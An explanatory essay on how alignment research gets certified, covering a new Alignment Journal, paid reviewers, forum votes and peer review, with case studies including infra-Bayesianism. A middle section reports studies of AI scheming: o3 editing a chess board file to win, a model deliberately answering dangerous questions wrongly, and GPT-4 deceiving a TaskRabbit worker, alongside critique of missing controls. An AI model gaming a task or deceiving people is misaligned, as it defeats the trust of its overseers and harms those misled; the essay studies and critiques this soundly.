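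The narrow scope makes sense for a journal that wants to avoid duplicating machine-learning conferences, which already accept experiments, but it means the journal can't certify most of what appears on the forums. At launch, the team had no plans to publish replications of experiments either, so a rerun like the one that challenged the results on illegible reasoning would probably still appear only as a post. But the later scope statement includes refutations of published results, which may allow a replication that bears on a theoretical claim.

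#### The preprint requirement

Each submission must already be public, under its authors' names, on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, so that readers can see the work during review. Combined with arXiv's new rule, this requirement could have blocked surveys and position papers, but the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. If arXiv recognises the journal's decisions, acceptance could give conceptual forum work a way onto arXiv.

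Unlike the Proceedings of ILIAD, the journal won't let authors publish the same work in another journal or conference. It will consider a substantially extended conference paper, for example one with new theoretical results, but adding proofs that the conference version left out is not enough. In return, authors get a fixed version of record with a DOI, which LessWrong posts lack.

### Does paying reviewers help?

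The Alignment Journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Its proposed schedule is more elaborate than the one for ODYSSEY.

| | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard fee |
| Speed bonus | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

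A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, or $1,500 for an excellent review delivered two weeks early if they also wrote the reviewer abstract. The team thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because it estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* ran a trial of offering reviewers $250, according to a HighWire Press (2025) report from a peer review congress in Chicago. The offer raised the completion rate from 42% to 50% and cut the turnaround from 12 days to 11, but quality scores did not improve.

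The extra reviews were expensive. If the percentages refer to invited reviewers and the journal pays only for finished reviews, 100 invitations would produce 42 reviews without payment or 50 for $12,500. Each of the eight extra reviews would cost about $1,560, because the journal would also pay reviewers who would have worked for free. Extending the scheme to the whole journal would cost $150,000 a year.

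This is fairly good evidence that a modest fee does not produce better reviews. It is less informative about the Alignment Journal's plan, which pays more and ties part of the fee to quality. On a 20-page paper, an "excellent" rating adds $500, more than the $400 a reviewer could earn by submitting the review on the first day. Independent researchers may also respond to money more than hospital doctors do, though nobody has tested this.

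Rewarding quality requires someone to recognise it. The experiment with padded reviews suggests that this is hard, so the journal's editors could mistake length for quality and pay double for a padded review. The team also worried that reviewers might dispute the ratings, or that editors might favour people they knew.

Some of the people the journal's team most wants can't accept payment, including many government researchers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, and many foreign students. The team plans to let them direct their fee to a charity, but admits that this is a weaker incentive.

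Payment may do more to recruit reviewers than to improve their reports. The founders hope it will persuade experts who doubt the new journal that reviewing for it isn't a waste of time, and the rise in completed reviews modestly supports this. The team has said it will change or drop the scheme if it has bad effects.

### The editors' workload

The ILIAD organisers took inspiration from Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for its interactive articles, but kept in mind why it had shut down. Distill's volunteer editors suspended it in 2021 after struggling with burnout from running it. The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD put a similar strain on its organisers, even though it had only nine papers.

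The Alignment Journal has taken some precautions. It has two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. It won't support interactive articles, because the team doubts they are worth the effort, and it may start by posting just PDFs.

The journal spends mainly on reviewers. It pays them and not editors, which the team gave as one reason for having reviewers write the published summaries. Editors still have to find reviewers, moderate the discussion, assess each report for payment and settle disagreements over the reviewer abstract. Until the journal adopts a formal system of governance, its senior editors also make acceptance decisions by consensus of the full board. Eight busy people can probably manage this for a handful of papers, but if submissions grow quickly, the journal could run short of editors' time before it runs short of reviewers.

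### Doubts about the new journal

When the team announced the journal, one commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including ideas that weren't yet clear even to their author. A team member replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it. They added that publishing work with less objective standards would be risky for a new technical journal, because "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt it. But they acknowledged that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited people to compile examples of the philosophy it should publish.

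The journal has since listed moral philosophy among its topics and added the philosopher Seth Lazar to its senior board. It still requires arguments precise enough to be wrong, which excludes much of what the commenter had in mind. Such unfinished ideas are probably better suited to a forum, where readers can help clarify them.

Another commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope that the journal would make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious. The team replied that the money wouldn't be worth the added bias and appearance of bias. It was more open to personal donations from those companies' current or former employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support. NTT Research, which belongs to a Japanese telecommunications company,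 contributed in kind.

Refusing the companies' money doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and some advisers also work for AI companies. Advisers don't normally handle papers, and one may serve as an ombudsman for complaints against editors. In a field this small, the journal would struggle to find enough experts without such ties, so limiting conflicts will depend largely on its rules for who handles which paper.

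A third reader thought the announcement seemed to address LessWrong users more than academics, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". A member of the team replied that this was just how they tended to talk and promised more conventional wording, but the next post in the series used "benchmaxxing", slang for chasing benchmark scores. The complaint matters because the journal needs reviewers from other fields who have never used the forums.

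### The opening in October 2026

The team first hoped to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. It later invited selected authors to submit and planned to open the journal to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open. They now call reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

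On that day the home page of the Alignment Journal listed four manuscripts under review and no accepted papers. Three were theoretical. One gave conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no single reviewer is trustworthy. Another was about when training an AI on an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe, and the third extended a proof that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment. The fourth manuscript was a survey of the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, which suggests that the rule against shallow surveys does not exclude all surveys.

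The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. Each paper had a link for volunteers, so the six vacancies will be an early test of whether researchers who comment freely on forum posts will also sign up for a full review.

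## What a post can certify, and to whom

The Alignment Journal is meant for theorems and precise arguments, so most forum research will never go through its review. Readers have to judge that research by the post's date, author name, votes and comments, and sometimes by its place in the Annual Review. Each of these helps answer some of the five questions of certification: whether a claim is correct, new, reproducible and important, and whether its author takes responsibility for it. How much they help depends on the kind of claim.

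Publishing any kind of post dates the claim and gives readers someone to question, provided the named author wrote the text. The other signals vary more from one kind of post to another.

| Kind of claim | What votes and comments can show | What the Annual Review can add | What still needs a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Interest, and sometimes a gap that a reader found | Whether people went on to use it | Every step, by a specialist in that area of mathematics |
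| Experiment | Interest, missing controls and, if the code is public, a rerun | Whether readers still believe the result | The result on other models or with proper controls |
| Conceptual argument | The main objections and the author's answers | Whether the idea still convinces people | Premises that most forum readers share |
| Judgement of what matters | What forum users want more of now | What they value a year or two later | The view of people who chose other approaches |

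### Proofs and the case of infra-Bayesianism

In August 2020, Alexander Appel, posting as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy presented a new mathematical theory of learning in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It addresses a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn assume that the truth is on the list. An AI in the open world can hardly meet that condition, because the world contains the AI itself and other systems just as complicated. If the truth isn't on the list, the learner can become confident in something false.

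In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent rates each plan by its worst expected result across the set, then picks the plan with the highest rating.

The difficulty is how such an agent should learn from what it sees. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Bet A pays $1 on black or yellow, and bet B pays $1 on red or yellow. A wins with probability 60/90 whatever the mix, but B's probability could be as low as 30/90, so an agent that judges each bet by its worst case picks A.

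Someone then draws a ball and reveals only that it isn't yellow. If the agent applies ordinary conditioning to every possible urn, A's worst case drops to zero, because the urn might contain no black balls. B's worst case is one in three. The agent now abandons its own plan and prefers B. It has no good reason to switch, because a yellow ball would have paid the same on both bets.

The theory avoids this by keeping a record of the value that the agent would have received in the branch it has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in compact form. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b an offset. It values a payoff f at λE[f] + b, with the average taken under μ. After the agent observes an event L, the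 pair becomes

(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps only the outcomes that fit the observation. The second adds the value of the other outcomes under the payoff g to the offset.

For an urn with k black balls, the yellow branch added (60 − k)/90 to the value of either bet, so Bet A is still worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 60/90 for every k. Bet B is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 30/90 when k is 60, so the agent sticks with A.

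#### What the forum showed

A reader can check an example like this in a few minutes, but the sequence it comes from lays the foundations of a theory, and the forum's signals give little indication of whether those foundations are sound. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* topic page shows 110 points, 62 comments and two reviews for the introduction. "Basic Inframeasure Theory", posted a day later with the underlying mathematics, has 39 points. One reader who summarised alignment research for others wrote that they had "finally understood" the sequence well enough to summarise it, and credited a podcast interview with Kosoy that came out more than six months after the first post. Probably few voters had gone through the proofs before then.

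Later work went to readers better able to check it. Kosoy's preprint *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is more than 140 pages long and applies sets of probabilities to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It proves limits on the learner's regret, which is how much it loses compared with the best possible choices. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends an existing theory of regret to hypotheses that are sets. Its upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems are learnable at a power-law rate. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) accepted the paper, which fills 83 pages of its proceedings.

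COLT's acceptance is much better evidence than the karma, because its referees specialise in this kind of mathematics and could compare the result with earlier work. Appel and Kosoy reported better bounds than anyone had found for two known problems, though Kosoy's own preprint had already covered one of them. They did not address how much computing the method needs. Acceptance still doesn't show that a referee read all 83 pages line by line.

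The forum discussion of the same paper helped at least one person understand the theory, but nobody in it tested a proof. The authors announced the paper as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and explained that "robust" in the official title means infra-Bayesian. One reader tried to restate the theory using a stock-trading firm as the example, and got a reply listing several mistakes. Another asked for a gentler explanation, and the authors suggested reading the paper, where the first 13 pages explain all the results.

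COLT accepted the later theory, not the 2020 posts. In a note added to the introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa say they no longer recommend the sequence to beginners because its notation is obsolete, and they suggest Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. They add that the old sequence contains some results "not covered anywhere else". Anyone who wants to rely on those results has to check them in the obsolete notation.

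#### A test in software

Aryal and colleagues tested the theory in another way, by programming an agent that uses it, which they describe as the first proof of concept. Given a single distribution, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian learner, and it did in four test environments.

Their most informative experiment used two slot machines that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In a "risky" world, the better machine occasionally costs the player 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed estimate. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected value.

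| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent started out badly wrong about the danger. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. In another test, the Bayesian agents started out certain of particular payoffs, and the team acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with an even-handed starting belief would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

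The program is good evidence that the definitions are precise enough to run as code and that they reduce to Bayes' rule where they should. It does not test the theorems about learning, because the problems had only a handful of options and no changing state. It is also not entirely independent, since the funding and logistics came from Kairos and SPAR, the mentoring programme where the team had its mentor. The venue was a workshop, which usually has lower standards for acceptance than a main conference.

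Aryal and colleagues also compared infra-Bayesianism with work in older fields, which the forum's votes could not do. Isaac Levi had developed a theory of belief based on sets of probabilities by 1980, and Peter Walley had developed one by 1991. Engineers were planning against the worst case in a set of models by 2005. The offset b is part of what distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from this earlier work. A statistician could have pointed this out in a comment in 2020, but only if they had come across the post.

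Because of forum publishing, one person appears under two names in the paper's reference list. The list credits the introduction to "Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy" and the post on inframeasure theory to Alexander Appel, who is Diffractor.

### Experiments and the missing control

In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)", a post on anomalous tokens that set off strange behaviour in language models. A token is a word or piece of a word in the fixed vocabulary that a model reads and writes. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of the anomalous tokens they found. Sander Land and Max Bartolo followed up with *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which presents a systematic method for finding tokens that appeared too rarely in training for a model to handle properly.

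A post can establish that such a thing happens, because any reader with access to the model can type the string and see the result. Finding out how many such tokens there are requires a search of the whole vocabulary, and finding out whether the problem is general requires searching several models. The strings in the original post are specific to the models of that time and are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful because a developer with a new model and a new vocabulary would have to search again.

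The difference between an example and a rate matters more in research on scheming, where the stakes are higher and a single transcript can be alarming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, people took it as evidence of real language, but nobody had counted how often an ape would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

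Summerfield and colleagues saw similar gaps in the scheming studies. In one, models losing at chess could alter the file that stored the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to do this in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accepted as a clear result. The rate for DeepSeek's R1 was 8%, but the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, so the model may just have been playing badly. In another study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, but it would have done the same if it were simply following instructions.

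They proposed a control that anyone could understand. If a study gives a model a goal, shows it hints of a conflicting one and reports that it sometimes switches, the researchers should also tell a model to recommend one dessert and inform it that another is better. If the model switches desserts just as often, the switching is a general response to mixed instructions, and the menacing story in the original study doesn't help explain it.

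A commenter can ask for such a control on the day a post appears, but running it requires the original prompts. Access to such materials affects whether others can test a claim more than the choice of venue does. Other forum users could test the claims about Othello and about R1's garbled reasoning because the authors had shared their code. An often-repeated story about GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit is much harder to test because the prompts and transcript aren't public. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

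Peer review could have helped here, because anyone who reads the method closely can see that a control is missing. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell in July 2025, none of the main studies they discussed had yet passed formal review. They credited the field with sharing data and code, and published their own critique as a preprint.

A careful label on a post does not always protect later readers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, opened one widely cited note by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than that in its published papers. An epistemic status is meant to give this kind of warning, but people who cited the note elsewhere could leave it out, and Summerfield and colleagues thought such results often ended up looking more certain than they were.

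### Conceptual arguments

Comments are most useful for conceptual arguments, since readers need no equipment to find a bad inference. In the thread on counting arguments, commenters separated two versions of a claim that people had been confusing. Votes are less useful, and they may do harm if readers mistake them for agreement.

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student researching AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, described how this can happen. Someone posts an intuitive case for a claim, and readers decide that it is worth investigating. Others notice how many people are saying so and conclude that the claim is probably quite plausible. Researchers start projects that assume it, and newcomers soon encounter it as common knowledge. Each person behaves sensibly, even though nobody has established the claim. Cohen thought the same process could just as easily start from a false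 claim, because people can find an intuition to support almost anything.

His example was the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought this was wrong, and asked where anyone had defended it in a peer-reviewed paper or an academic book. He had published a peer-reviewed argument that advanced AI trained by reward would very likely kill everyone under certain conditions. So referees had been willing to accept an alarming conclusion when the author stated the assumptions it depended on.

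Cohen's account is plausible but has no data behind it, and he didn't claim that most unreviewed work is wrong. It fits what karma measures, since a high score is evidence that many people found an idea worth looking into. The Annual Review can correct some of this because voters consider whether the idea still seems right, but many of them will have spent the intervening year or two among people who take it for granted. An expert who rejects the shared starting point, or has never heard of it, would test the argument in a way that neither karma nor the Review does.

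### Judgements of what matters

Referees don't settle a paper's importance either, as a dispute over one of Cohen's papers shows. A leading conference on AI theory had published his proof about a particular design for a learning agent. He said it showed that, with one parameter set high enough, the agent would not aim to kill everyone and would still be at least as intelligent as a human. He thought most AI safety researchers would have been astonished to find such a theorem in the academic literature. The Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment.

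Another researcher, who liked Cohen's work and had put a paper of his on a syllabus, answered that the summary was misleading. The theorem applied only if somebody could build an agent of that design, if the agent's initial beliefs included the truth about the world, and if it had a human mentor who knew that truth. The researcher thought that writing theory for peer review tempts people to add assumptions that make a proof manageable but the result less relevant.

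Cohen rejected the point about the mentor, saying the theorem would hold even if the mentor were "a two-year-old or a corpse". The researcher then made a weaker claim, that the system would be only as safe as its mentor. Another commenter defended the paper for at least stating its assumptions, saying that most work relies on similarly strong ones and often leaves them unstated.

Cohen agreed that the truth had to be among the agent's initial beliefs, which is the assumption infra-Bayesianism tries to do without. How much his theorem matters therefore depends on how often a real AI could meet that condition. The conference didn't need to settle that question to accept the proof, and 22 upvotes don't settle it either. Readers learned more about the theorem's importance from the two researchers' brief argument than from the acceptance or the votes.

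COLT's referees judged Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism paper as a contribution to learning theory, which similarly leaves open whether it brings anyone closer to a safe AI. That remains the authors' judgement, for forum readers to weigh. When they announced the paper on the forum, Appel and Kosoy reported a close link with Garrabrant induction, a theory of reasoning about mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. They took the link as a sign that they were on the right path, because the two theories had been developed separately. The published abstract doesn't mention the link.

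Popularity is an especially poor guide when money has helped to create it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, because he has a rival view of the field to promote. But if grants draw people into a subject, those people will tend to vote for posts about it, and the votes will partly reflect where the grants went. The Annual Review's delay does not fix this, because the same people may still hold the same grants a year later.

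### Who accepts the signal

Most of the people who know these votes best belong to the community that casts them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that community from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They developed the research at Princeton, according to a notice from Princeton CITP. They asked how the community keeps itself going, and examined its online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

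Their main claim is that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They group web forums with career advice as community-building, and treat research as a separate activity. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what people say there, and then reads safety papers posted on the same sites. By the time such a reader votes on research, the forums have already shaped their idea of what is worth researching.

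Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and chose not to examine rival groups in depth, so their account can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, string theory or the critics' own field. Tracing where a belief came from also doesn't show that it is false. Their account does explain why an outsider may not accept agreement among forum users as independent confirmation.

Shared funding and social ties give outsiders another reason for caution. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. A small circle of like-minded donors also supports several programmes that train new alignment researchers. Many people in the field work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and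 some live together or date. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Even so, someone who points out a serious fault in a post may be criticising a friend, a future employer, or a project favoured by whoever will read their next grant application.

Summerfield and colleagues observed that a small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the scheming papers, and that these people belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They warned of a constant risk of "groupthink". Researchers in this community may be inclined to read an ambiguous transcript as the behaviour they fear.

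Academics outside the community often go further and ignore the forums. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers take its users for beginners who don't realise how little they know. He had also asked alignment researchers why they avoid the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Those who gave the first reason were treating publication as a way to talk to people they already knew. One result, according to researchers in language processing who complain about it, is that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods that language processing already has.

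### Cohen's case for peer review

Cohen argued that policymakers, funders and journalists should not treat forum approval as a form of peer review. He reasoned that when many groups have tried hard to answer a practical question about how to organise people, and they agree, a small group should adopt their answer even if it has clever reasons for another. Nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it where they can. He was sure academics would say that comments and upvotes on LessWrong do not count as peer review.

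Cohen offered some reasons why they might be right. Many commenters aren't experts, and because they can't block publication, authors have less reason to take them seriously. When an argument ends unresolved six replies deep, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the argument. The community also relies on some assumptions it has never defended to outsiders' satisfaction. Cohen admitted he didn't know which of these differences mattered, but said his case didn't depend on them.

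That is an awkward way to argue about an institution whose results people can measure. Journals without outside referees were once the convention, and machine learning researchers have moved most of their reviewing to conferences and their reading to preprints. Under Cohen's definition, work also counts as peer reviewed if everyone with the expertise to follow it agrees that it is correct. He added this condition because Einstein's papers didn't go through referees. A forum post could meet it if enough qualified people read the post and publicly agreed that it was correct.

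His practical advice is stronger than his general rule. He says researchers should look into unreviewed claims that would matter if true, then try to turn them into papers that outside referees can judge. If a claim keeps failing, he thinks people should be very reluctant to base their worldview on it. Infra-Bayesianism went through roughly this process in the five years between its first posts and the COLT paper.

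### How far the replies go

Defenders of the forums can answer that much of this criticism appeared on the forums. Cohen published his criticism on the EA Forum, Krueger wrote on LessWrong, and a LessWrong user posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper there. An editor picking three referees might never have thought of any of them. Open threads let in critics nobody would have invited, and the author can't quietly suppress what they say. This fully answers the charge that the community shuts out dissent.

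Being open to critics doesn't ensure that anybody answers them. The LessWrong post about Ahmed and colleagues' paper drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify its main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the remaining comment was about formatting. The most upvoted reply to Cohen, which its author called "somewhat of a digression", disputed his aside about his own theorem. Two threads prove little, but a journal editor would at least have told somebody to respond to the main argument.

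The forums' sheer number of readers is also worth less than it seems if they share assumptions. Imagine that each reader has a 30% chance of noticing an ordinary flaw, and that one flaw in five lies in something all regular readers believe, so that none of them will notice it. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Ten readers who judge independently would all miss an ordinary flaw 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or about 3%. Counting the shared blind spot as well, the chance that a flaw survives is

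0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 22%.

Adding forty more readers of the same kind lowers the chance that everyone misses a flaw only to 20%. Adding one outsider to the original ten instead lowers it to about 16%, if the outsider has the same 30% chance of spotting any given flaw.

The calculation assumes that the outsider understands the post, but forum users often say that referees elsewhere know too little about alignment to write a useful report. The COLT paper is a good counterexample for mathematics. Appel and Kosoy wrote it for readers who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism, in terms that learning theorists already used, and it was accepted. They left the claims about alignment on the forum. An argument about scheming may have no neighbouring field whose terms fit so well, so the objection about expertise is much stronger for conceptual work than for proofs. It also applies to the forums themselves,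 where one participant in *Review AI alignment posts* thought typical commenters knew too little machine learning to judge the details of a paper.

Conference decisions are noisy too. A second committee at NeurIPS would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This noise is a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof of quality, but it doesn't address the problem of shared blind spots. Random disagreement between referees tends to average out when authors resubmit or more people review the work, but adding reviewers doesn't correct an assumption they all share.

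Academic reviewers have their own assumptions and funders. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the *First Monday* issue that included Ahmed and colleagues' paper. The editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Donors worried about AI can also fund university institutes and conference symposia, and one critic on the EA Forum complained that this buys authority for the ideas they favour. The acknowledgements of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* list MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, along with a British government agency, ARIA. Although such donors had mostly funded the work, review at COLT was still worth having because its referees don't usually depend on them for their next grant.

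The charge of groupthink is also too broad. Alignment researchers argue fiercely in public over whether training produces schemers and whether sparse autoencoders were a waste of effort. But these are mostly disputes over how to deal with dangerous AI among people who already agree that it may come soon. They are not evidence that anyone has tested that shared expectation, which worried Summerfield and colleagues. It also worried Cohen, who complained about premises nobody had defended to outsiders.

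How much decision-makers lose by waiting for reviewed work depends on the claim. Nobody lost much by waiting five years for infra-Bayesianism to reach a conference. Findings about current models go out of date far sooner, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful. A government with its own technical staff less often has to choose between trusting a post and waiting for a journal, because it can rerun the experiment with the missing control if it has the authors' prompts.
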